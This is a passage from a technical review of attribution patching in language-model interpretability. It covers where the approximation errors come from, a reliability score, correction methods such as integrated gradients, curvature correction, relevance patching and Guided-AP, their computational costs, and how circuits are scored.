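These results agree with Nanda's. Estimates are good for the typical attention head and poor for the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error for the output of a whole MLP layer was 45.6%, compared with 5.4% for an attention head. Estimates are even better for very small patches. When Zhang and Wang patched individual sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the estimated and exact effects was at least 0.9996.

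The typical error across heads is a poor guide to the error for the heads that matter most. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the top-5 relative error is 18.07%, while the median error over its heads is 4.9% when the replacement activations come from other prompts and 13.2% when they are zeros. The top-5 and median measures differ in more than the choice of heads, so one can't be subtracted from the other.

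In one test, the choice of output measure had a smaller effect. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, the error was 33.3% for the raw logit, 38.9% for the logit difference and 40.9% for the log-probability, with overlapping confidence intervals. Probability and log-probability gave almost identical errors, which suggests that the patches were too small for the two measures to differ much. With larger patches, saturation can make them differ greatly.

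The error figures from different studies of attribution patching therefore can't be compared directly. Baroni and colleagues summed errors in a rescaled logit difference, while Zhang and Wang's percentages refer to log-probabilities. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that even the results of exact patching depend on the corrupted prompt, the output measure and the definition of a component.

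### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network, not from the patched component. For MLP neurons in three model families, they compared the curvature of the activation function at the neuron's input, f″(z), with the curvature of the model's output with respect to that same input, which also includes every later layer. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the activation function's, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates using the activation function's curvature alone raised the error above 750%.

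An attention head's output enters the residual stream through a matrix, which is a linear step. Any curvature must therefore arise later, in normalization, in the attention patterns and neurons of later layers, or in the final softmax. This is consistent with GPT-2 small responding more smoothly to later heads, which have fewer steps after them.

The evidence is weaker for neurons. If a = f(z) is the neuron's activation, the chain rule splits the curvature into two parts:

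$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2}=f''(z)\,\frac{dM}{da}+f'(z)^2\,\frac{d^2M}{da^2}$$

The first part comes from the neuron's own activation function, and the second from the rest of the network. The first part contains a slope, dM/da, that converts a change in the neuron's activation into a change in the output. Zhang and Wang write their local correction as ½f″(z)δ², which leaves out this slope. The slope differs between neurons, so omitting it could explain some of the low correlation and much of the 750% error.

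In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35.2% for patches just before the activation function and 4.3% for patches just after it. The network beyond the neuron is the same in both cases, so the activation function probably causes much of the error for neurons patched at the input, and the later layers cause the error for heads.

### A score for unreliable estimates

If the curvature term is large compared with the estimate, the estimate is probably wrong. Zhang and Wang turn this into a *reliability score*,

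$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A high score means low reliability. At 0.1, the omitted curvature term is a tenth of the estimate, and at 1 it is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Computing the score takes a second backward pass but no exact patching. Differentiating the dot product of the gradient and δ gives Hδ directly, which avoids computing the enormous matrix H.

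On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score's rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. Zhang and Wang also used the score to detect bad estimates, meaning those with an error above 50%. A randomly chosen bad estimate scored higher than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. About 3% of the unflagged estimates were bad.

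The score was less reliable at identifying bad estimates for components with the smallest patches or effects. Zhang and Wang sorted the components into four equal groups, first by the size of the patch and then by the size of the exact effect. Outside the lowest group, a bad estimate scored higher than a good one more than 97% of the time in every model. In the lowest group, the estimate in the denominator is often close to zero, which probably makes the ratio unstable.

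The share of flagged components varies across models and experiments. At the same threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 7.0% of components in a different experiment on Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Zhang and Wang do not explain why the results of the two Pythia-410M experiments differ, but the mix of heads and neurons may not have been the same.

The reliability score covers only the curvature at the starting point, so it can miss large errors. The following table applies it to a single attention weight whose pre-softmax score changes while the other pre-softmax scores stay the same. The last column is the actual error divided by the estimate, the ratio that the reliability score is meant to predict.

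| Starting weight | Change in score | Estimated change in weight | Exact change | Reliability score | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.968 | −8 | −0.25 | −0.96 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.001 | +10 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 5.0 | 95 |
| 0.5 | +10 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

The score is accurate for a small change. It also correctly flags the two saturated weights in the middle rows, although it greatly understates the error for the weight that starts at 0.001. It fails in the last row because a weight of 0.5 is at the steepest point of the softmax curve, where the curvature is zero. The score is therefore 0, even though the estimate is five times too large.

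### Errors in the ranking

Researchers often use attribution patching to choose which components to patch exactly, so the order of the estimates matters more than their sizes. In GPT-2 small on IOI, head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) has the seventh-largest exact effect of the 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimates 0.174, which is too small by a factor of 4.4, and ranks the head 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 by exact patching would miss it. Its reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3, so the estimate would have been flagged, but the score again understated the error, which was 3.4 times the estimate.

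L4H11 is an exception in an otherwise good ranking, since attribution patching found 19 of the true top 20 heads on this task. On other tasks, the method was much worse at identifying the top heads. The table gives the average share of the five heads with the largest exact effects that were also among the five with the largest estimates.

| Model | IOI | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 81.6% | 31.3% |
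| Gemma-2-2B | 86.8% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6% | 46.2% |

On factual recall in Pythia-410M, attribution patching thus found fewer than two of the five most important heads on average. The rest of the ranking can still be good. Zhang and Wang measured the agreement over all heads by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of heads is in the right order and 0 if the order is random. The highest value was 0.72, for Gemma-2-2B on factual recall, where the top-5 relative error was 51.71%. The lowest was 0.35, for Pythia-410M on IOI, where that error was only 22.34%. (They averaged the estimates over all prompts before computing τ, whereas the top-5 figures seem to average over prompts afterwards, and this may account for some of the contrast.)

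Attribution patching can also work on one model and fail on another even when the task and output measure are the same. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two robot-control models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They corrupted the instructions by replacing words with synonyms, broader terms or the names of objects absent from the scene, by reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or by deleting the instruction. They then patched the self-attention output in each layer of the part of the model that generates movements. Their output measure was the squared error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

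The correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5. The π0.5 correlation is not significantly different from zero, so its estimates were almost useless even for ranking layers. The GR00T N1.7 estimates could still be the wrong size despite their high correlation, because estimates that were all half the true value would have a correlation of 1.

The estimates for π0.5 were worst for reversed directions. In four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were strongly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest a threshold or saturation effect that only reversed directions trigger. The squared error also adds some curvature, but it can't be the whole explanation because they used the same measure for GR00T N1.7. The two models also differ in how the instruction reaches the part that generates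 movements. Without the reversed directions, the rank correlation for π0.5 rose from 0.097 to 0.251, but the ordinary correlation rose only from 0.089 to 0.097, so the other kinds of corruption also gave poor estimates.

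## Which corrections to attribution patching work, and what do they cost?

To make attribution patching more accurate, one can take gradients at several points along the patch, add the curvature that a single gradient leaves out, change how gradients pass through the nonlinear steps, or patch a few components exactly and learn from the errors. The alternative is exact patching, which needs only one forward pass per component per prompt. Some of the most accurate corrections take more computation than that.

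### Integrated gradients

Attribution patching uses the slope of the output measure at the start of the patch. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, uses the average slope over the whole patch. With M, a and δ as before,

$$\Delta=\int_0^1\nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt\;\approx\;\frac1S\sum_{k=1}^{S}\nabla M(a+t_k\delta)\cdot\delta$$

The integral equals the exact effect of the patch, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Averaging the gradient at S points approximates the integral, and the error shrinks as S grows.

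Integrated gradients for separate components takes a forward and a backward pass for every point and every component, with the activation set to an intermediate value. Zhang and Wang calculate that ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days for one task. Exact patching would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Integrated gradients for separate heads is therefore useful for checking other estimates, as Zhang and Wang do, but not as a faster substitute for exact patching.

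Circuit searches use a version that needs much less compute, *EAP-IG* (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which moves all the activations together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes it as averaging the gradient over several points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs, then multiplying that average by each component's change in activation. Ten points take ten forward and ten backward passes, however many components the model has.

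EAP-IG scores each component as the others change with it, so it does not estimate the effect of patching that component alone. Suppose the output is the product of two heads' activations, each of which rises from 1 to 2. Patching either head alone raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. When both heads move together, the gradient for each head is the other head's activation, which averages 1.5 along the way, so EAP-IG gives each head a score of 1.5. The two scores add up to 3, the effect of patching both heads at once.

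Scores of this kind may suit a circuit search, where many components change together. Zhang and Wang tested EAP-IG on six model-task combinations from MIB, a circuit discovery benchmark, and measured how much of the model's behaviour the circuits recovered and how far they deviated from the full model. Its circuits recovered more than those from ordinary attribution patching in all six cases, but deviated more in the three that used Gemma-2-2B. The recovery score reached 3.29 in one of those three, presumably because a circuit without the suppressive heads can outperform the full model. Zhang and Wang also mention EAP-GP, a 2025 method that targets saturation, as another way to find more faithful circuits.

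### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the leading term that attribution patching omits, ½δᵀHδ. The Hessian-vector product Hδ takes one extra backward pass, so the gradient and the correction take two. For large patches, they divide the change into K equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

$$\hat\Delta_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla M(a_{k-1})\cdot\frac{\delta}{K}+\frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right],\qquad a_{k-1}=a+\frac{k-1}{K}\,\delta$$

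In theory, the upper bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps, K, so five steps should reduce that bound by a factor of 25.

This table compares the methods on single attention weights, where the score of one position changes and the other scores stay the same.

| Method | Backward passes | Weight of 0.968, score falls by 8 | Weight of 0.2, score rises by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
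| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.25 | 0.80 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 2 | −1.18 | 2.00 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 10 | −0.97 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 4 | −0.96 | 0.78 |
| Exact change in the weight | – | −0.96 | 0.77 |

One correction step improves the estimate of the first weight, although it overshoots, but makes the second estimate far worse. The softmax curve bends upwards at a weight of 0.2 but flattens long before the score has risen by 5, so a correction based on the initial bend gives an impossible weight of 2.2. Uncorrected attribution patching is nearly right in the second case by luck, because the slope first rises and then falls.

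Zhang and Wang's measurements show the same pattern. The following table gives top-5 relative errors, in percent, for a selection of their model-task pairs. (This is the error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a share of the range of effects.)

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
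| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

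On IOI, five steps reduce the error by more than 80% in three of the four models. In the fourth, Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, because the patches are so large that the curvature at the starting point predicts their effect poorly. Five steps undo this increase but leave most of the original error.

Zhang and Wang write that one step reduces the top-5 relative error for attention heads by 72% to 90%. Across their fourteen model-task pairs, however, one step lowers that error by 4% to 62% in twelve, lowers it by 92% in one (Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, their least certain result), and raises it in one. The range of 72% to 90% matches their figures for the median error over all heads, which fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. That median is a poor guide to the error for the few heads with large effects.

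### An error that more steps do not remove

The corrections barely reduce the error on factual recall, and the remaining error probably doesn't come from curvature along the patch. Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect of each head as the number of points grows, yet with ten points the error in Pythia-410M is still 63.91%. If curvature were the cause, going from one curvature step to five should have removed most of the error, but it fell only from 65.58% to 64.41%.

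A floor like this could appear if the gradient runs and the exact patches measured slightly different interventions, for example because they used different starting activations. An extremely sharp bend between the sampled points could also produce it. Zhang and Wang do not investigate the cause, so some of the 40% to 69% errors on factual recall may not come from the linear approximation.

IOI in Pythia-410M has a similar floor. Zhang and Wang report that five curvature steps had a lower error there than integrated gradients with 35 points (18.03% against 18.47%) and used 3.5 times less compute. But integrated gradients with only ten points, which takes the same compute as the five steps, had an error of 17.26%. Extra points should not make integrated gradients worse, so differences of about one percentage point on this task mean little. At equal compute, the two methods were statistically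 tied on seven of nine tasks, and the curvature correction did better on the other two.

Integrated Hessians, a related method from 2021, did consistently worse than the five-step correction. It gives the curvature term a coefficient of ¼ instead of the ½ that the expansion requires, because it was designed to measure interactions between inputs.

### What a curvature correction costs

Zhang and Wang describe correcting all components at once with a single Hessian-vector product for the combined patch. This takes 2.8 times as long as attribution patching on GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. However, the combined product also includes interactions between components. In the example with two heads whose activations multiply, the output is linear in each head, so the score for patching one head alone needs no correction. The combined product still adds 0.5 to each head's score, giving 1.5 instead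 of the correct 1. EAP-IG also gives 1.5.

These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that, for attention heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI, the combined size of a head's interactions with the others was typically 77 times that of its own curvature when all 1,152 heads were included. A single combined product is therefore a poor substitute for separate ones when estimating each head's own effect.

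Computing Hessian-vector products separately is slow. In the same paper, one product on Qwen3-8B took about as long as 15 exact patches, partly because the exact patches ran in batches of 16. Batching the products would narrow the gap, but each would still need a forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch needs only one forward pass.

Zhang and Wang reduce computation by correcting only the components that their reliability score flags. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 captured 97% of the full correction's gain with 28% of its computation. With the threshold at 0.3, the median error fell by only 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B. A researcher could instead run exact patches on the flagged components, which would take less time than separate curvature corrections and leave no error.

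### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes only the backward pass of attribution patching. It multiplies the change in an activation by a *propagation coefficient* from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the gradient. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

The coefficients come from treating parts of each nonlinear step as constants:

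- In a normalization layer, the scale is a constant.
- In an activation function such as GeLU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, the factor is a constant.
- In the gated MLPs of Qwen2 and Gemma 2, where one part of the layer multiplies another, the gradient through the product is halved so that relevance does not double.

Another rule holds attention patterns constant, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in their experiments, so gradients still flowed through the attention softmax as usual.

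They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in which the two names were swapped. For each method, they computed scores for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and correlated them with the exact effects.

| Model | MLP: attribution | MLP: relevance | Attention: attribution | Attention: relevance | Residual stream: attribution | Residual stream: relevance |
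|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
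| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where attribution patching is weakest. For attention outputs, attribution patching was already accurate in six of the eight models, leaving little room for improvement.

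A few large values can dominate a correlation of this kind. Nanda found that the first MLP was the only layer output in GPT-2 small that attribution patching estimated badly, so that layer may explain much of the 0.195. The correlations also don't show whether the estimates are the right size. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, relevance patching was better than attribution patching but still not very accurate.

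### Why a cruder approximation can beat the true gradient

Treating a varying quantity as constant can be more accurate than using the true gradient, because the true gradient is the right slope only for very small changes, and a patch can make a large one.

The relevance patching rules all replace the derivative f′(x) of a nonlinear step with the ratio f(x)/x. This ratio is one divided by the scale for normalization, Φ(x) for GeLU, and x (half the derivative) for x². It is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (x, f(x)). It therefore gives the exact change in the step's output when a patch sets the step's input to zero, but not necessarily for other patches.

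The next table shows the effect on the output of a GeLU neuron when its input changes.

| Change in input | Exact change in output | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
| 0.5 to −0.5 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.69 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| −1 to −2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.16 |

The ratio is more accurate than the gradient when the patch moves the input towards zero or across it. It is less accurate when the patch moves the input further from zero, and in the last row it has the wrong sign. The finite slope therefore explains why the ratio does better for some neurons, but also predicts that it does worse for others.

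Holding the normalization scale constant is exact when a patch replaces the residual stream with one of equal norm, and streams from two indirect object identification (IOI) prompts with swapped names probably have similar norms.

However, normalization may not matter much here. Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching of the residual stream was no more accurate in a GPT-2 small model without normalization. In GPT-2, relevance patching differs from attribution patching only in how it treats normalization and activation functions, so the activation functions more likely explain the improvement in the residual stream. Testing the rules one at a time would settle the question, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not do this.

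Their own explanation is that gradients become noisy in deep networks. The slope of GeLU ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13 and can change sign with a small change in the input, while Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1. An error in one layer's slope affects the estimates for every earlier layer, so a smoother coefficient may give a better estimate over many layers even if it is less accurate in any single layer. This fits the finite-slope explanation, because a slope over a wide interval averages out local bends.

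A direct test would use the slope over the actual change, (f(x′) − f(x)) / (x′ − x). Relevance patching already runs both prompts, so the values needed to compute this slope are available. Liang and colleagues use rules of this kind in DeltaTrace, but to attribute a response to the words in the prompt. *Whose Effect Is It?* takes the gradient at the midpoint of the patch, which gives the exact effect if the curvature is constant. This method can also be inaccurate for large patches. For the saturated attention weight in the earlier table, it estimates a change of −1.83, while the exact change is −0.96.

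### GIM

GIM, which Edin and colleagues proposed in 2025, also changes the backward pass through the attention softmax and normalization. According to Zhang and Wang, it removes a softmax gradient term that reflects self-repair. When one attention weight falls, the softmax redistributes that weight to other positions, which may supply the same information. A gradient that includes this redistribution makes the first position look unimportant.

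An exact patch of one component includes the redistribution, so a method that removes it is probably estimating something else. Zhang and Wang's comparison with exact patching supports this. GIM had a higher top-5 relative error than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error rose from 18.07% to 54.71%. The exception was Greater-Than in the same model, where the error fell from 44.06% to 41.35%. GIM was also worse at finding the most important heads. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads included an average of 24.4% of the true top five, compared with 46.2% for attribution patching.

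The result was the opposite for the typical head, so a correction can improve most estimates while making the few that matter most worse. In a smaller comparison on Pythia-410M with 20 prompts, GIM lowered the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. AtP*, whose attention fix recomputes the softmax exactly, lowered it to 2.9%.

GIM is meant for finding circuits made of connections between components, and Zhang and Wang accept that their tests do not invalidate it for that purpose. They did not include it in their circuit benchmark, so their results do not show how much it helps there.

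### Learning from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measures some components exactly and uses their errors to adjust the estimates for the rest, without changing the gradient. This works only if the errors have some structure. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components account for 80% of the total error. The errors also tend to have the same sign, and a component's error on one prompt resembles its error on other prompts of the same task.

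For a single prompt, the procedure with a budget of 256 exact measurements is as follows:

1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw 64 components evenly from the groups.
3. Patch these 64 exactly and find the median of their errors.
4. Patch the 192 components with the largest remaining estimates exactly.
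5. Add the median error to all the estimates that are still unmeasured.

Suppose five unmeasured components have errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and −0.01, and the median error of the sample is 0.03. Adding 0.03 to each estimate lowers the total absolute error from 0.13 to 0.06, although the last component's estimate gets worse.

On the 14,336 MLP neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had 17% lower error on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement than a baseline that used the same running time to patch the components with the largest estimates exactly. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B.

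In a subset of the Gemma prompts, the absolute errors of attribution patching added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the total absolute effects, and Guided-AP lowered this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. The gain over exact checks fell to between 10% and 23% when the researchers computed the final logits at higher numerical precision.

The sample has to represent ordinary components, because components with large estimates evidently have different errors from the rest. In a control, applying the median error of the 256 components with the largest estimates to the others raised the error in eight of nine settings and almost doubled it on IOI in Gemma.

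### Errors that recur across prompts

In an analysis of many prompts, Guided-AP can learn each component's error from earlier prompts. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each task, concentrating on the heads with the largest estimates. They then added each head's average error to its average estimate over 100 new prompts, without making any exact measurements on those prompts.

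On factual completion, using measurements from 13% to 18% of the heads to correct the gradients reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. Using the same measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the gradients, so the improvement comes from combining measurements with gradients.

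The correction raised the error of the average effects on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B by 52% and had no established benefit on subject-verb agreement. A correction improves an average only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.3, a correction of 0.5 leaves an error of 0.2, but a correction of 0.7 leaves 0.4. Measuring a head only on prompts where its estimate is large can easily produce a correction that is too large for other prompts, and the researchers think this bias explains the failure.

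Learning the correction also takes time. Where the correction helped, the researchers project that it would save that much time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, spending the same time on exact checks was better in every setting.

### The prices side by side

The Guided-AP paper also times the other methods on the same hardware. The table shows the error and running time per layer for the neurons of Gemma-2-9B on IOI. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. The gradient-based corrections were applied only to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

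| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Guided-AP, 256 exact measurements | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 1.313% | 73.76 |
| Curvature correction, four steps | 1.314% | 131.52 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0 | 125.24 |

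The gradient-based corrections have nearly identical errors because each makes the estimates for the 256 selected neurons almost exact and leaves the other 14,080 unchanged. Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took slightly less time than correcting 256 of them with four curvature steps. On factual completion and subject-verb agreement, it also took less time than four-point integrated gradients on 256 neurons.

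These timings depend on the implementation, and exact patching runs faster in batches. Still, they show that exact patching is not always the slower option. It is slow when there are many components and prompts, but so is any correction that treats each component separately.

### Ranking, magnitudes and circuits

Attribution patching followed by exact patching of the leading candidates is usually enough to find the most important components. In the Guided-AP experiments on single prompts, this found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Corrections barely change the overall ranking. Zhang and Wang's one-step curvature correction changed the rank agreement with exact patching from 0.568 to 0.567 on IOI in GPT-2 small, and from 0.719 to 0.734 on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B.

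Corrections matter more for components near the cutoff between those a researcher checks and those they ignore. Attribution patching ranks head L4H11 of GPT-2 small 27th, and the one-step correction moved it up to 12th, closer to its true rank of 7th. On Greater-Than, the five-step correction raised the share of the true top five heads found from 70.1% to 83.2%. Relevance patching is the better first screen for MLP outputs and residual streams, because it takes no more compute than attribution patching and tracked the exact effects more closely in all eight models.

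High correlations and good rankings don't guarantee accurate effect sizes. For a few hundred components, exact patching is simplest and requires the least computation. Guided-AP is useful for estimating the effect of every neuron in a layer, or average effects over thousands of prompts, provided that a test on held-out prompts confirms that the errors recur. Some estimates need no correction. In Pythia-410M, a curvature correction lowered the median error only from 4.3% to 4.0% for neurons patched after the activation function, but from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons patched before it.

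When searching for circuits, whether the selected components reproduce the behaviour together matters more than how accurately each one is estimated. In Zhang and Wang's benchmark, five curvature steps scored better than EAP-IG on both measures in five of six cases. However, they computed a separate correction for each connection between components, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched for circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M and found that relevance patching matched integrated gradients with ten steps, while needing only one backward pass. They tested one small model on one task, subject-verb agreement.

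Circuits from different methods can differ greatly. Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and relevance patching to six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so they can't both have been close to the exact effects. The two methods' circuits for the same task, built from the top 10% of components on each example, shared only 23% of their combined members, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP layers made up more than 90% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits.

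Li and Subramani then removed each circuit from the model. When EAP-IG had chosen the components, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When relevance patching had chosen them, the difference was 5.4 points. Removing random sets of the same size usually reduced accuracy less than removing either circuit. Both methods therefore found components that the models need, but mostly ones they need for every task.

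## Do effects measured one component at a time add up to the model's output?

Effects measured one component at a time usually do not add up to the model's output, even when each measurement is exact. Activation patching shows what happens when one component changes and the rest of the model responds, but a prediction depends on all the components together. Researchers therefore also test circuits by keeping a chosen subset of components and patching everything else at once. These tests include interactions that separate measurements miss, but the usual scores can still hide large differences between the circuit and the full model.

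### Two components that each add 2 to a logit

Suppose that tokens A and B start with equal logits, and that each of two components adds 2 to A's logit.

| Step | A's probability before | A's probability after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one component | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.381 |
| Add the other one as well | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.101 |
| Add both together | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.482 |

Measured alone, each of the two components raises the probability by 0.381. Adding both effects to the starting value of 0.5 gives an impossible probability of 1.26. If the measurement starts with both components present, the sum instead underestimates their combined effect. Removing either one lowers the probability by only 0.101, so the sum predicts 0.780 with both removed, but the actual value is 0.5.

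The log-odds of A rise from 0 to 2 and then to 4, so the two effects add up on that scale. Using log-odds removes only the non-additivity that comes from the softmax. Suppose a logit difference is 3 as long as at least one of two heads is intact. Removing either head then has no effect, but removing both has an effect of 3. If the difference of 3 instead requires both heads, removing either one has an effect of 3, so the individual effects sum to 6, while removing both has an effect of only 3. GPT-2 small's name movers and their backups resemble the first case.

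One can also construct scores that add up by design. In Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, the score is *conductance*, an older measure that follows each activation a while the input moves in K small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

$$I(a)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Here x^k is the input after k steps, a^k is the activation on that input, and M is the output measure. EAP-IG uses the same gradients but multiplies each by an equal share of the activation's total change. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and stays constant in the second half, where the gradient is 5. EAP-IG gives it a score of 3, and conductance gives it 1.

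If a set of connections together carries everything from input to output, their conductances add up to the total change in the output, given enough steps. If the two components in the example grow together, each receives 0.241, half of the joint effect. Adding one component has an effect of 0.381 and removing one has an effect of 0.101, so the conductances add up to the total but predict neither result.

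### The cross terms

Let δ_i be the change that a patch makes to component i, and let Δ_i be the exact effect of that patch alone. For components in the same layer, which do not affect one another, the second-order expansion of the joint effect is

$$\Delta_{\text{all}}=\sum_i\Delta_i+\sum_{i<j}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j+\text{higher-order terms}$$

where H_ij contains the mixed second derivatives of the output measure with respect to components i and j. Each *cross term* describes how far a change in one component alters the slope for the other. Correcting the estimate for each component separately leaves these terms out. Components in different layers interact in a further way, because patching the later one overwrites whatever the earlier one did to it.

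In the two-token example, the log-probability of A has a second derivative of −0.25 at the start. If each component adds 0.5 to A's logit, the cross term is −0.0625, close to the exact shortfall of −0.058. If each adds 2, the cross term is −1.00 but the exact shortfall is only −0.457. For the probability itself, the same additions of 2 give a shortfall of −0.280, although the cross term is zero because the softmax curve has no curvature at 0.5. The expansion works for small changes, as attribution patching does, but effects can fail to add up even when the cross term is zero.

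The number of pairs among n components is n(n − 1)/2. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B form about 103 million pairs. Measuring pairwise interactions exactly takes a separate run of the model for each pair. A single Hessian-vector product gives the sum of each component's interactions with all the others, but it does not show which pairs are responsible.

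### How researchers score a circuit

Researchers test a circuit by running the model on a prompt and replacing every signal outside the circuit. The replacement can be the signal from a prompt without the relevant information (*resampling*), an average over many prompts, zero, or a constant fitted to keep the output close to the full model's. The components inside the circuit compute as usual on the inputs they receive.

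The most common score is faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, write it as

$$F=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the average logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model's average. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, and it can be negative.

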